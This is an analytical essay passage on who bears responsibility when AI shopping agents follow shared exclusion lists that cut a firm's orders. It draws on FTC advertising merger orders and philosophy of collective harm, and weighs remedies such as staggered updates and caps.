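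A shared exclusion list for shopping agents resembles a wheel, with the list maker at the hub and hundreds of thousands of subscribers as the spokes. It would usually have no rim, meaning no agreement among the subscribers. Each subscriber can avoid a coffee roaster whether or not anyone else does, and loses nothing to a rival by being the only one. Subscribers' exclusions could still have a correlation close to 1 because they use the same list.

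The case would be different if the subscribers were businesses. Suppose rival cafés buy their beans through AI agents, and their trade association maintains a list of roasters to avoid. If each café follows the list because the others have promised to, the cafés have an agreement among themselves, which could be a group boycott.

The closest parallel to the FTC's allegations would be an agreement among developers. Suppose three developers each handle 30% of a roaster's orders. If one excludes the roaster by default, the roaster could lose up to 30% of its orders, and users who want its coffee could switch to another agent. If all three agree on a common list that excludes the roaster, the loss could reach 90%, and users would have little reason to switch. They would have lost the chance to choose between different standards, as the FTC says advertisers did.

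### The critics and the FTC's answer

Public Knowledge (2025), a group that campaigns on technology and free expression, disputes the FTC's account of who decides where ads run. It says agencies recommend where to advertise, while clients choose and set the safety rules in writing. On this view, tens of thousands of advertisers with their own standards make these decisions, not a few agencies.

Public Knowledge also argues that choosing where to advertise is a form of expression, and that an agency has a right not to associate with publishers whose values it rejects. The FTC could not directly order a company to be politically neutral, so the group believes the FTC should not make neutrality a condition of approving a merger.

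The group expects the order to make agencies cautious even about actions it permits. An agency might recommend a poor-quality site to a client because leaving it out could look political. Clients would have to do more of their own research, and the publisher counts could expose them to political attacks. The FTC would then create a record of who refuses whom, which the order otherwise stops Omnicom from sharing.

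The possible penalties help explain this fear. TechFreedom put the maximum at $53,088 per violation in 2025 and noted that the FTC might count every publisher separately for every advertiser. If it did, an agency that applied one forbidden list of 50 sites for 1,000 clients would commit 50,000 violations and face a maximum penalty of about $2.7 billion.

Ferguson had already answered part of this criticism. He wrote that Omnicom could follow any lawful instruction from a client and that nobody would have to advertise beside content they disliked. The order targeted collusion and ready-made exclusion lists that encouraged advertisers to join boycotts. The final version also lets Omnicom make everyday business decisions on its own, including which clients to pursue, as long as it complies with the other clauses.

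This answer protects clients that already know which sites they want to avoid, because they can tell the agency. It does less for clients that hired an agency for that advice, because the agency is not allowed to apply its own list based on the three grounds. The FTC did little to address this problem when it finalised the order. It sent almost identical form letters to twelve commenters, including Public Knowledge and TechFreedom (FTC, 2025).

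TechFreedom also questions the connection to competition law. It describes businesses in a segregated Southern town that agree to stop advertising in a racist newspaper. Each business benefits in a sense when its rivals join, because no rival then gains an advantage by continuing to advertise, but their purpose is still to oppose racism. TechFreedom argues that the same may be true of advertisers who avoid a website together, and that their ultimate purpose should decide the case.

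That argument is strongest for advertisers acting on their own convictions, and weaker for agencies that agreed to offer their clients the same product, because those clients might have wanted something different. Because the cases were settled, no court had to decide which description fits the Big Six. Omnicom (2025) welcomed its order as consistent with giving clients neutral advice, while TechFreedom suggests that the company may have accepted it to avoid delaying the merger.

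The orders can also hurt NewsGuard, a list maker they do not name. NewsGuard can still publish its ratings, but the largest agencies can no longer rely on them by default to decide where clients advertise. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) reported in February that NewsGuard was suing the FTC. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that a panel of appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm that the FTC's investigation and the merger settlement had caused.

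### Applying the line to shopping agents

The orders cover advertising, so applying them to shopping is an inference. Under similar rules, a developer would have the agency's role and a user would have the client's. The three grounds would probably not cover a roaster listed for allegedly cheating its growers, since that is a complaint about conduct, but they could cover one listed because its owner supports an unpopular political party. The table shows how the wording might apply to the second roaster.

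| How the agent comes to exclude the roaster | Omnicom order's wording | WPP and Dentsu orders' wording |
|---|---|---|
| The user types the roaster's name | allowed | allowed |
| The user tells the agent to follow a campaign group's list | unclear | probably allowed |
| The user ticks "avoid political firms" and the developer chooses the names | unclear | unclear |
| The developer switches on its own political list for everyone | forbidden | forbidden |
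| The developer offers one user's political list to other users | forbidden | forbidden |

In some cases, it is unclear whether a customer has given enough direction. TechFreedom asks whether an advertiser has given "express direction" if it ticks a box to avoid hate speech and the agency combines existing lists to match. The case of a user who writes "avoid companies with bad politics" is even less clear, because the developer's model picks which firms to avoid.

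Automatic updates raise another difficulty, because a subscriber who directed the agent to follow a list gave no instruction about firms added later. The FTC says the Omnicom exception covers a client's "express and individualized direction". Read strictly, that phrase would require the developer to ask the subscriber before applying each new entry.

Asking subscribers to approve each new entry could slow the demand shock considerably. In the opening example, 450,000 agents stopped buying overnight. If a tenth of the subscribers had approved the entry in the first week, only 45,000 agents would have stopped by then. The total might still grow for months, but the roaster would have time to respond.

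The ban on sharing lists would have a less predictable effect. A developer could not offer a library where users copied one another's political lists, but the 2026 wording might allow a user to post a list on a website and other users to tell their agents to adopt it. The rule would reduce the roaster's lost orders only if the extra effort discouraged some people from following the list.

The required counts may be the easiest part to adapt. A developer could record how many agents exclude each firm, and how many of those exclusions come from the same list. If 450,000 agents refused the roaster and 440,000 of them followed one campaign group, the second figure would show that the group's list was the one to correct. Totals for large numbers of users would reveal little about any individual. But Public Knowledge's concern would still apply if a government used the figures to pressure list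 makers it disliked.

### Why households may get different treatment

Agreements among agencies draw scrutiny under competition law because agencies are supposed to compete for clients. Households that buy coffee don't compete for customers, so a household that shares its exclusion list with a neighbour doesn't deprive a customer of a better service or gain a commercial advantage. US law also gives some protection to political boycotts by consumers, as the Mississippi case showed.

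An agency that applies its own political list uses its clients' money for a purpose they may not share, whereas a household that subscribes to a list spends its own money. The order's ban on passing lists would therefore be hard to justify for households in general. Friends tell one another which shops to avoid, and a rule against sharing that advice would restrict ordinary speech.

A developer cannot claim all of this protection for itself, because it competes with other developers and handles purchases for users who may not know about a list. A developer that writes a political list or turns one on for every user is acting more like an agency than a household. If it only applies a list that each user chose, the users' reasons seem to matter more than the developer's.

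The Sherman Act's ban on agreements would also not cover a single developer with 60% of shopping agents that used one list for all of them, which is one of the simplest ways to cause a large shock. The roaster would then have to rely on the rules against abuse of monopoly power, which would require it to show more than the loss of its own orders. The Omnicom order has a similar limit. Public Knowledge points out that it restricts arrangements with outsiders, so more than 1,500 agencies within the group can coordinate with one another.

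## Who answers for the effect under five designs

Competition law offers the coffee roaster little help against a single developer whose agents all follow one exclusion list, and it doesn't settle whose act the refusals are. That depends partly on how the roaster's name reached the agents. In the example used here, the roaster gets 100,000 orders a day, and 12% of them come from people whose shopping agents, all run by one developer, now refuse to buy from it. The roaster loses 12,000 orders a day under each of the five designs below, but different people cause the loss.

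### Five routes to the same loss

| How the agents come to exclude the roaster | Who chose the roaster | Who set the date | Who could foresee the total | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users type its name | each user | each user | the developer, by counting | each user, for their own orders |
| Users pick it from the developer's menu | the developer, then each user | each user, once the name is on the menu | the developer | the developer, by leaving it off |
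| Users subscribe to an outside list that updates itself | the list maker | the list maker and the developer | the developer, and the list maker roughly | either of them |
| Users state a value and the model derives the names | nobody in particular | the developer, when it changes the model | the developer, by testing | the developer |
| Users get a default list | the developer | the developer | the developer | the developer |

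Responsibility is clearest when users type the roaster's name themselves, because each user thought of the roaster and told an agent to avoid it. So many people would rarely do this in the same week without a common prompt, such as a television report about the growers, and even then the loss would build up gradually. The developer could prevent the loss only by disobeying its users, but it would still be at fault if its agents blocked a different roaster with a similar name.

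With a menu, the developer writes the options. Suppose the menu lists 30 firms under the heading "accused of underpaying workers". Users can't tick a firm that the developer left out, and some will tick all 30 without reading the names. The developer has decided that an accusation is enough to list a firm, and has chosen to list the roaster but not its rivals.

Under a subscription, the list maker chooses the names, but the developer still decides how often agents fetch the list and whether users hear about changes. A campaign group may know that 450,000 people follow its list without knowing how many of them buy the roaster's coffee. The roaster knows its own sales but not who subscribes. The developer's records could show both who subscribes and who buys the coffee, so the developer could work out before the update that 12,000 orders a day were at stake.

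When users state only a value, such as fair treatment of workers, a new version of the model can drop the roaster from many baskets at once without any person having considered it. The developer could discover this in advance by running the old and new versions on the same stored instructions. If the new version would drop the roaster for 5% of users, a test on the instructions of 1,000 users should show about 50 new exclusions.

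A default list is entirely the developer's work. Users could switch it off, but they didn't choose which roaster to exclude or when, and many may not know the list exists.

### Whether one subscriber's refusal makes a difference

A subscriber might say that one bag of coffee makes no difference to a roaster that sells 100,000 a day. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades, but they were writing about pollution, voting and factory farming, so applying their arguments to shopping agents and the roaster is an inference.

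In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that turns up a thousand machines by one notch. No victim can feel a single notch, but together the thousand presses cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, and that people should ask whether their act belongs to a set of acts that together harm others.

Parfit's principle applies to people who know these facts and believe that enough others will act. A subscriber who forgot the list months ago doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a user who typed the roaster's name without knowing that anyone else had. A developer with a running count of refusals comes much closer to meeting it. Unlike torturing people, buying coffee elsewhere is permissible, so the principle would count against subscribers only if their combined effect were one they ought not to cause, for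 example because the entry was false.

On Parfit's account, a group can also be too large. Suppose a cart that is about to carry water to thirsty men in a desert is already full. Someone who arrives with another pint has no moral reason to pour it in, because the cart would just overflow. Similarly, if the roaster would start paying its growers properly after losing 5,000 orders a day, someone who knew it had already lost 12,000 would have no such reason to join the boycott. Subscribers usually can't know this unless someone publishes the number.

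*What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988) withdrew the appeal to groups and argued that the effects of single acts are enough. In one version of its torture case, a torturer's nephew presses the button on a holiday, when the machines are already halfway up. Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether other torturers or a flash of lightning put them there. On this view, a subscriber whose refusal loses the roaster one order answers only for that order, whether a list or a snowstorm stopped the other 11,999. Adding the roaster to the list is also a single act, but it loses the roaster all 12,000 orders.

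*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) also looks at single acts but allows for chance. A butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most customers have no effect on the order, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken's suffering. The same arithmetic applies to a roaster that buys one sack of beans for every 200 orders. A customer who stays away has a 1 in 200 chance of cancelling a whole sack, so the expected reduction is the beans for one order.

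The calculation depends on the buyer not knowing how many other people will buy. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, just as he would for 66. Someone who knew there would be 66 other customers would therefore know that their own purchase harmed no chickens. Kagan accepts that a person who judges acts by their results would then have no objection to the purchase.

When subscribers share an exclusion list, the harm it causes may not depend on any one of them. Suppose a coffee roaster will close a warehouse if it loses 10,000 orders a day. If customers decide independently, the total changes gradually and may at some point be just below 10,000, so that one more refusal closes the warehouse. With a shared list, a new entry can raise the loss from almost nothing to 12,000, and each subscriber can truthfully say that the warehouse would have closed without its refusal. The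 list maker can't say the same, because the warehouse would have stayed open without the new entry. A developer that could have held the update back can't say it either.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the argument from expected effects more generally. One reason, explained in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that supply chains contain buffers, such as a roaster's three-month stock of beans. Someone who knows about these buffers can be surer that one purchase is far from any threshold than someone reasoning from averages alone.

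Kagan also claims that in every such case there is a point where a single act matters. Gunnemyr (2024) writes in *Making a vague difference* that the philosopher Julia Nefsky found serious shortcomings in the argument for this claim but did not show it to be false. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that the claim is false, and that the appeal to expected value fails even in some cases that do have such a point.

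Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help without making a difference, as long as it is not superfluous. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls a contribution superfluous if it plays some causal part but makes no progress towards the outcome. Nefsky (2023), *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, illustrates the difference with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change, so a $10 bill buys two bars and the last $2 buys nothing. A refusal to buy coffee could add to the pressure on the roaster even if no single order would change its mind. Refusals after the roaster has met the campaign's demands would be superfluous, like the last $2.

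Nefsky doubts that merely belonging to a group is a reason to act. If adding water to the cart matters only as a show of solidarity with the thirsty men, holding up a banner would do just as well. The same objection applies to an agent's silent refusal, since a subscriber who wanted only to show support for the growers could do so far more visibly.

Subscribing looks more like joining a group action than ordinary shopping does. Katz argues in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* that a purchase contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing but is hard to see as joining a group action. A subscriber has picked a campaign and let it direct future purchases. People who separately typed the roaster's name, or who asked only for "ethical" coffee, are not taking part in a shared project.

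The dispute over small acts therefore makes it unclear how much responsibility a subscriber bears. A developer can't argue that its acts are small, because each of its decisions about updates, models and defaults affects thousands of orders.

### When nobody seems responsible

A developer might still argue that it was one of many contributors. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds individuals responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

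Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. A developer might say that if it refused to carry the campaign group's list, a rival would. The rival could say the same about the developer, and if the excuse worked for both, nobody would be responsible for a list that both carried.

Ignorance is a better excuse, unless it is deliberate or negligent. On Thompson's view, an executive can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely. A developer that changed its model without comparing the old and new versions could therefore still answer for dropping the roaster. A developer that can't count refusals because it keeps exclusion lists on users' devices is harder to judge, since it may have chosen that design for privacy rather than to avoid knowing.

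Sometimes, however, an outcome may have no responsible person behind it. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. They hold a person responsible for an outcome only if three conditions are met:

- The person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- The person's conduct contributed causally to the outcome.
- The person could reasonably have done something less likely to contribute to it.

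In one example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Each helped cause the missed meeting, but nobody is responsible for it, because each friend was equally likely to go to either place and so neither had a better option.

When a model derives the names, there could be such a void in responsibility for the effect on the roaster. The users gave a reasonable instruction, and the engineers improved the model's general accuracy without thinking about coffee. But if the engineers could have run an easy test that would have revealed the change, then unlike the two friends, they had a better alternative to what they did. A void would remain only for effects that no reasonable test could reveal.

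Braham and van Hees also prove that when no single person can dictate the result, a procedure can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to be fragmented, meaning that people answer for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee chooses among Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. The vote is tied, and the chair chooses Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped create the tie and so shares responsibility for hiring someone in that field, but not for hiring a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round.

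Responsibility for the 12,000 orders lost under a subscription can be divided similarly, and no one party answers for the whole loss. The list maker answers for naming the roaster, the developer for making the change take effect overnight, and the subscribers for letting someone else direct their agents.

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a case in which a group decides something that every member opposes. Suppose the list maker is a panel of three people, and it can list a firm only if the evidence is sound, the offence is serious and a boycott would help the growers. The first member doubts that a boycott would help, the second that the offence is serious, and the third that the evidence is sound. Each therefore thinks the roaster should stay off the list. But the panel votes on the three questions separately, each passes two to one, and the roaster goes on the list.

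Pettit argues that none of the members is responsible for this decision, which leaves the organization itself to answer for it. Braham and van Hees disagree, but their reply depends, as Duijf and Van De Putte explain, on whether members may vote untruthfully. The first member could have kept the roaster off the list by also voting that the evidence was unsound, but that would have been a false answer. It seems strange to blame people for answering honestly, and it may be better to blame whoever chose the voting procedure.

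In his later paper, Parfit disagrees with Pettit and holds that blame attaches only to individuals. The roaster may not need to settle this because, as Thompson points out, a fine can compensate victims and deter misconduct whether or not an organization is a moral agent. But if only the organization answers for the effect, everyone inside it may escape responsibility, including an executive who ignored a warning about the update.

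### The developer's defence

The developer's best argument is that its users authorized each refusal. A human assistant who buys groceries for a family and obeys a note to avoid the roaster is not running a boycott. The argument is strong when users typed the name themselves, and still fairly strong when they chose a campaign group's list, since they accepted the group's future decisions. It is weaker when a user wrote only "avoid bad employers", because the user authorized a purpose and the model chose the firm. With a default list, the developer relies on permission the user may never have knowingly given, even if a court accepted it, as German judges did for ad blocking.

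Giving all sides equal access to the tool does not produce equal effects, although a developer could also argue that such a tool favours no side. The roaster's critics can exclude it, and its admirers can exclude its rivals or tell their agents to prefer it. Equal access matters because a developer that carried only the lists it agreed with would be choosing the winners. But a cause with a million supporters can do more damage than one with a thousand, and the tool makes it easier to punish a firm than to argue with it.

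Withholding lists is also a choice. If the developer banned them, the roaster would keep receiving up to 12,000 orders a day from people who wanted to avoid it. They could still type its name to exclude it, but many would never hear about the growers. Refusing only some lists, as the makers of Out of Site planned to do, also means taking a position. A ban would therefore not be neutral, and the developer has to answer for its choice whether it carries a list or withholds it.

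The case against the developer rests on what it alone can see and change. A subscriber sees one basket, and the roaster sees sales fall without knowing why. The developer can count the refusals across all its users and decide whether they start tonight or next month. It also does more than pass on instructions when it writes the menus, sets the defaults and builds the model that interprets vague wishes.

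The developer's power to change the design is a better basis for holding it responsible than its knowledge of the total number of refusals, because that power exists whether or not the developer approves of the users' reasons. If knowledge alone created responsibility, developers would have a reason to inspect their users' purchases and overrule choices they disliked. Knowing the total also does not make every refusal the developer's act. A telephone company might notice that thousands of customers had cancelled orders with the same shop on the same morning, but it would not have cancelled them.

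### Causing, enabling and endorsing

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three kinds of involvement as one. A developer causes an exclusion when its own decision puts the roaster's name into the agents. It enables an exclusion when it supplies a tool that lets someone else add the name. It endorses an exclusion when it presents the judgement about the roaster as sound, for example by placing a campaign group's list under "recommended". A developer can enable a list without endorsing it.

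A person can also be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz in which two people are having a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The person fetching the drinks did nothing wrong but may still owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost, because it was their picnic too.

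Similarly, a developer that enables a shared list might owe the roaster an explanation and a way to report errors, even if it has not wronged the roaster. The table suggests what the developer would answer for under each design.

| Design | The developer's part | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Typed names | enables | carrying out the instruction accurately |
| Menu | enables, and may endorse | which firms it offers and how it describes them |
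| Subscription | enables, and controls the speed | the update schedule, notices to users and errors it knows about |
| Stated value | causes, together with the user | how the model interpreted the words and which sources it used |
| Default list | causes, and normally endorses | the names, the evidence and the timing |

Blame requires something more than being answerable, such as carelessness or bad faith. Suppose the campaign group adds the roaster to the exclusion list on Monday and the developer's agents apply the change. On Thursday the roaster sends the developer an audit proving that it paid its growers in full. The developer has been answerable since Monday, but so far it has done nothing obviously wrong. If it checks the audit, finds it convincing and still lets its agents apply the entry for months without telling subscribers, it shares the blame for the later losses.

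When users state a value instead of using a list, the developer has a stronger duty to explain exclusions, because there is no list maker to do so. The roaster could ask a campaign group for the evidence behind its list, but would learn little from asking thousands of users who wrote only "avoid bad employers". Only the developer can find out which sources led the model to exclude the roaster, and even the developer may struggle to give a reliable account.

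Whether a participant is acting politically depends on the purpose, message and effect discussed earlier. A campaign group may be acting politically while the developer that carries its list is not. But a developer that presets a list of firms because of their owners' politics could hardly claim that it isn't acting politically.

### Slowing the loss from 12,000 orders to 400

Thompson proposes to look forward as well as back when assigning responsibility. People with the knowledge and power to correct a faulty structure are responsible if they leave it in place, even if many others contributed to the damage. For a developer, the speed of an update is an obvious feature to reconsider.

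Suppose the campaign group adds the roaster and the developer passes the change to every subscriber's agent overnight. The roaster loses 12,000 orders the next day. If the developer instead updates one thirtieth of the agents each day, chosen at random, the loss on day d is

orders lost = 12,000 × d ÷ 30 = 400 × d

This assumes that subscribers order at a steady rate and that nobody overrides the entry.

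| Day | Orders lost with an immediate update | Orders lost with the update spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 400 |
| 7 | 12,000 | 2,800 |
| 15 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Total for the 30 days | 360,000 | 186,000 |

The daily loss ends up the same, but the roaster has time to cut its bean orders, rearrange shifts and dispute the entry. If the campaign group finds a mistake and every agent drops the entry after ten days, the roaster loses 22,000 orders instead of 120,000.

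If the entry is correct, the same delay protects a firm that cheats its growers. Suppose the roaster's board will vote in a week on whether to pay what it owes, and the campaign group wants the boycott to put pressure on the board before then. The roaster would lose 84,000 orders in those seven days with an immediate update, but 11,200 with the slower one. Over the month, the roaster would receive 174,000 orders because of the delay, all from people who had asked their agents to follow the list.

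The developer must also decide how quickly to remove a name. If it spreads removals over 30 days as well, the roaster loses another 174,000 orders after the campaign group clears it, the same number that the slow start saved. Adding and removing names at the same slow pace therefore delays the loss without reducing it, if the listing lasts at least 30 days. Adding names slowly but removing them immediately would reduce the loss, but would favour target firms over campaigners.

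A delay may still be sensible when the developer can't tell whether an entry is true. Parfit's 1988 paper describes ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal odds for each shaft. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine in either case. Someone who doesn't know where the miners are should close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly save more. A staggered update is a similar compromise, too slow if the entry is true and too fast if it is false. Whether it is worth choosing depends on how often the list maker is wrong and how quickly errors are found.

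### Remedies that also take a side

Asking subscribers to confirm each new name would bring the decision back to them. But most people may never reply, so the result would depend on how the developer treated silence. Suppose subscribers who account for 20% of the 12,000 orders approve the entry, those who account for 10% reject it, and the rest ignore the question. The roaster would lose 2,400 orders a day if silence meant no and 10,800 if it meant yes, so the developer's choice would settle 8,400 orders, compared with 3,600 settled by replies.

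Showing where a list comes from interferes less with users' choices. An agent could display who maintains the list, who pays for it, when the roaster was added and what evidence the list maker gave. Users might stop using the list if they learned that a rival coffee company had paid for the entry. But a rule requiring members' names could also silence honest campaigners, such as a small group that criticises a powerful firm and may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

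If the developer published totals, the roaster could see that its missing orders had a common source, and latecomers could judge whether the boycott was already large enough. Publishing totals could also make the boycott grow through publicity and herding. A developer that published totals only for large boycotts would help the campaigns that were already winning.

A cap limits the damage most directly. If no list could remove more than 5% of a firm's orders, the roaster would lose 5,000 orders a day instead of 12,000. The other 7,000 would come from subscribers whose agents had to ignore the list, and the developer would need a rule, such as a lottery, to choose those subscribers. The cap would also restrict only campaigns with wide support. To apply the cap, the developer would need the roaster's total sales figures, which it might not have.

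Caps make more sense for exclusions that users did not choose by name. If a new version of a model would remove more than 1% of a firm's orders, the developer could hold it back until a person had checked the reasons. Users would keep every choice they had knowingly made, although some would wait longer for an agent that followed their values more closely. The simplest remedy for a political default list is to leave it switched off.

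Thompson would have named overseers make these decisions and answer for the design. They should understand the system well and be independent of the people who profit from it. The two aims conflict, because the developer's own engineers know most about its updates, while outsiders are freer to criticise them. The monitor at Omnicom, whom the company pays but can't freely dismiss, is one attempt at a compromise. A similar monitor could investigate complaints from target firms and list makers.

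The developer could limit its own discretion by fixing the rules before anyone knew the next target. If every addition to the list took 30 days, the developer could not speed up boycotts it supported or slow down those against its business partners. The delay would still benefit target firms in general. The rule would also need exceptions, since agents should not wait a month to stop buying coffee that contains a dangerous mould. Campaigners would then have reason to describe their complaints as urgent, and the developer would have to decide whether a complaint about unpaid growers could wait.
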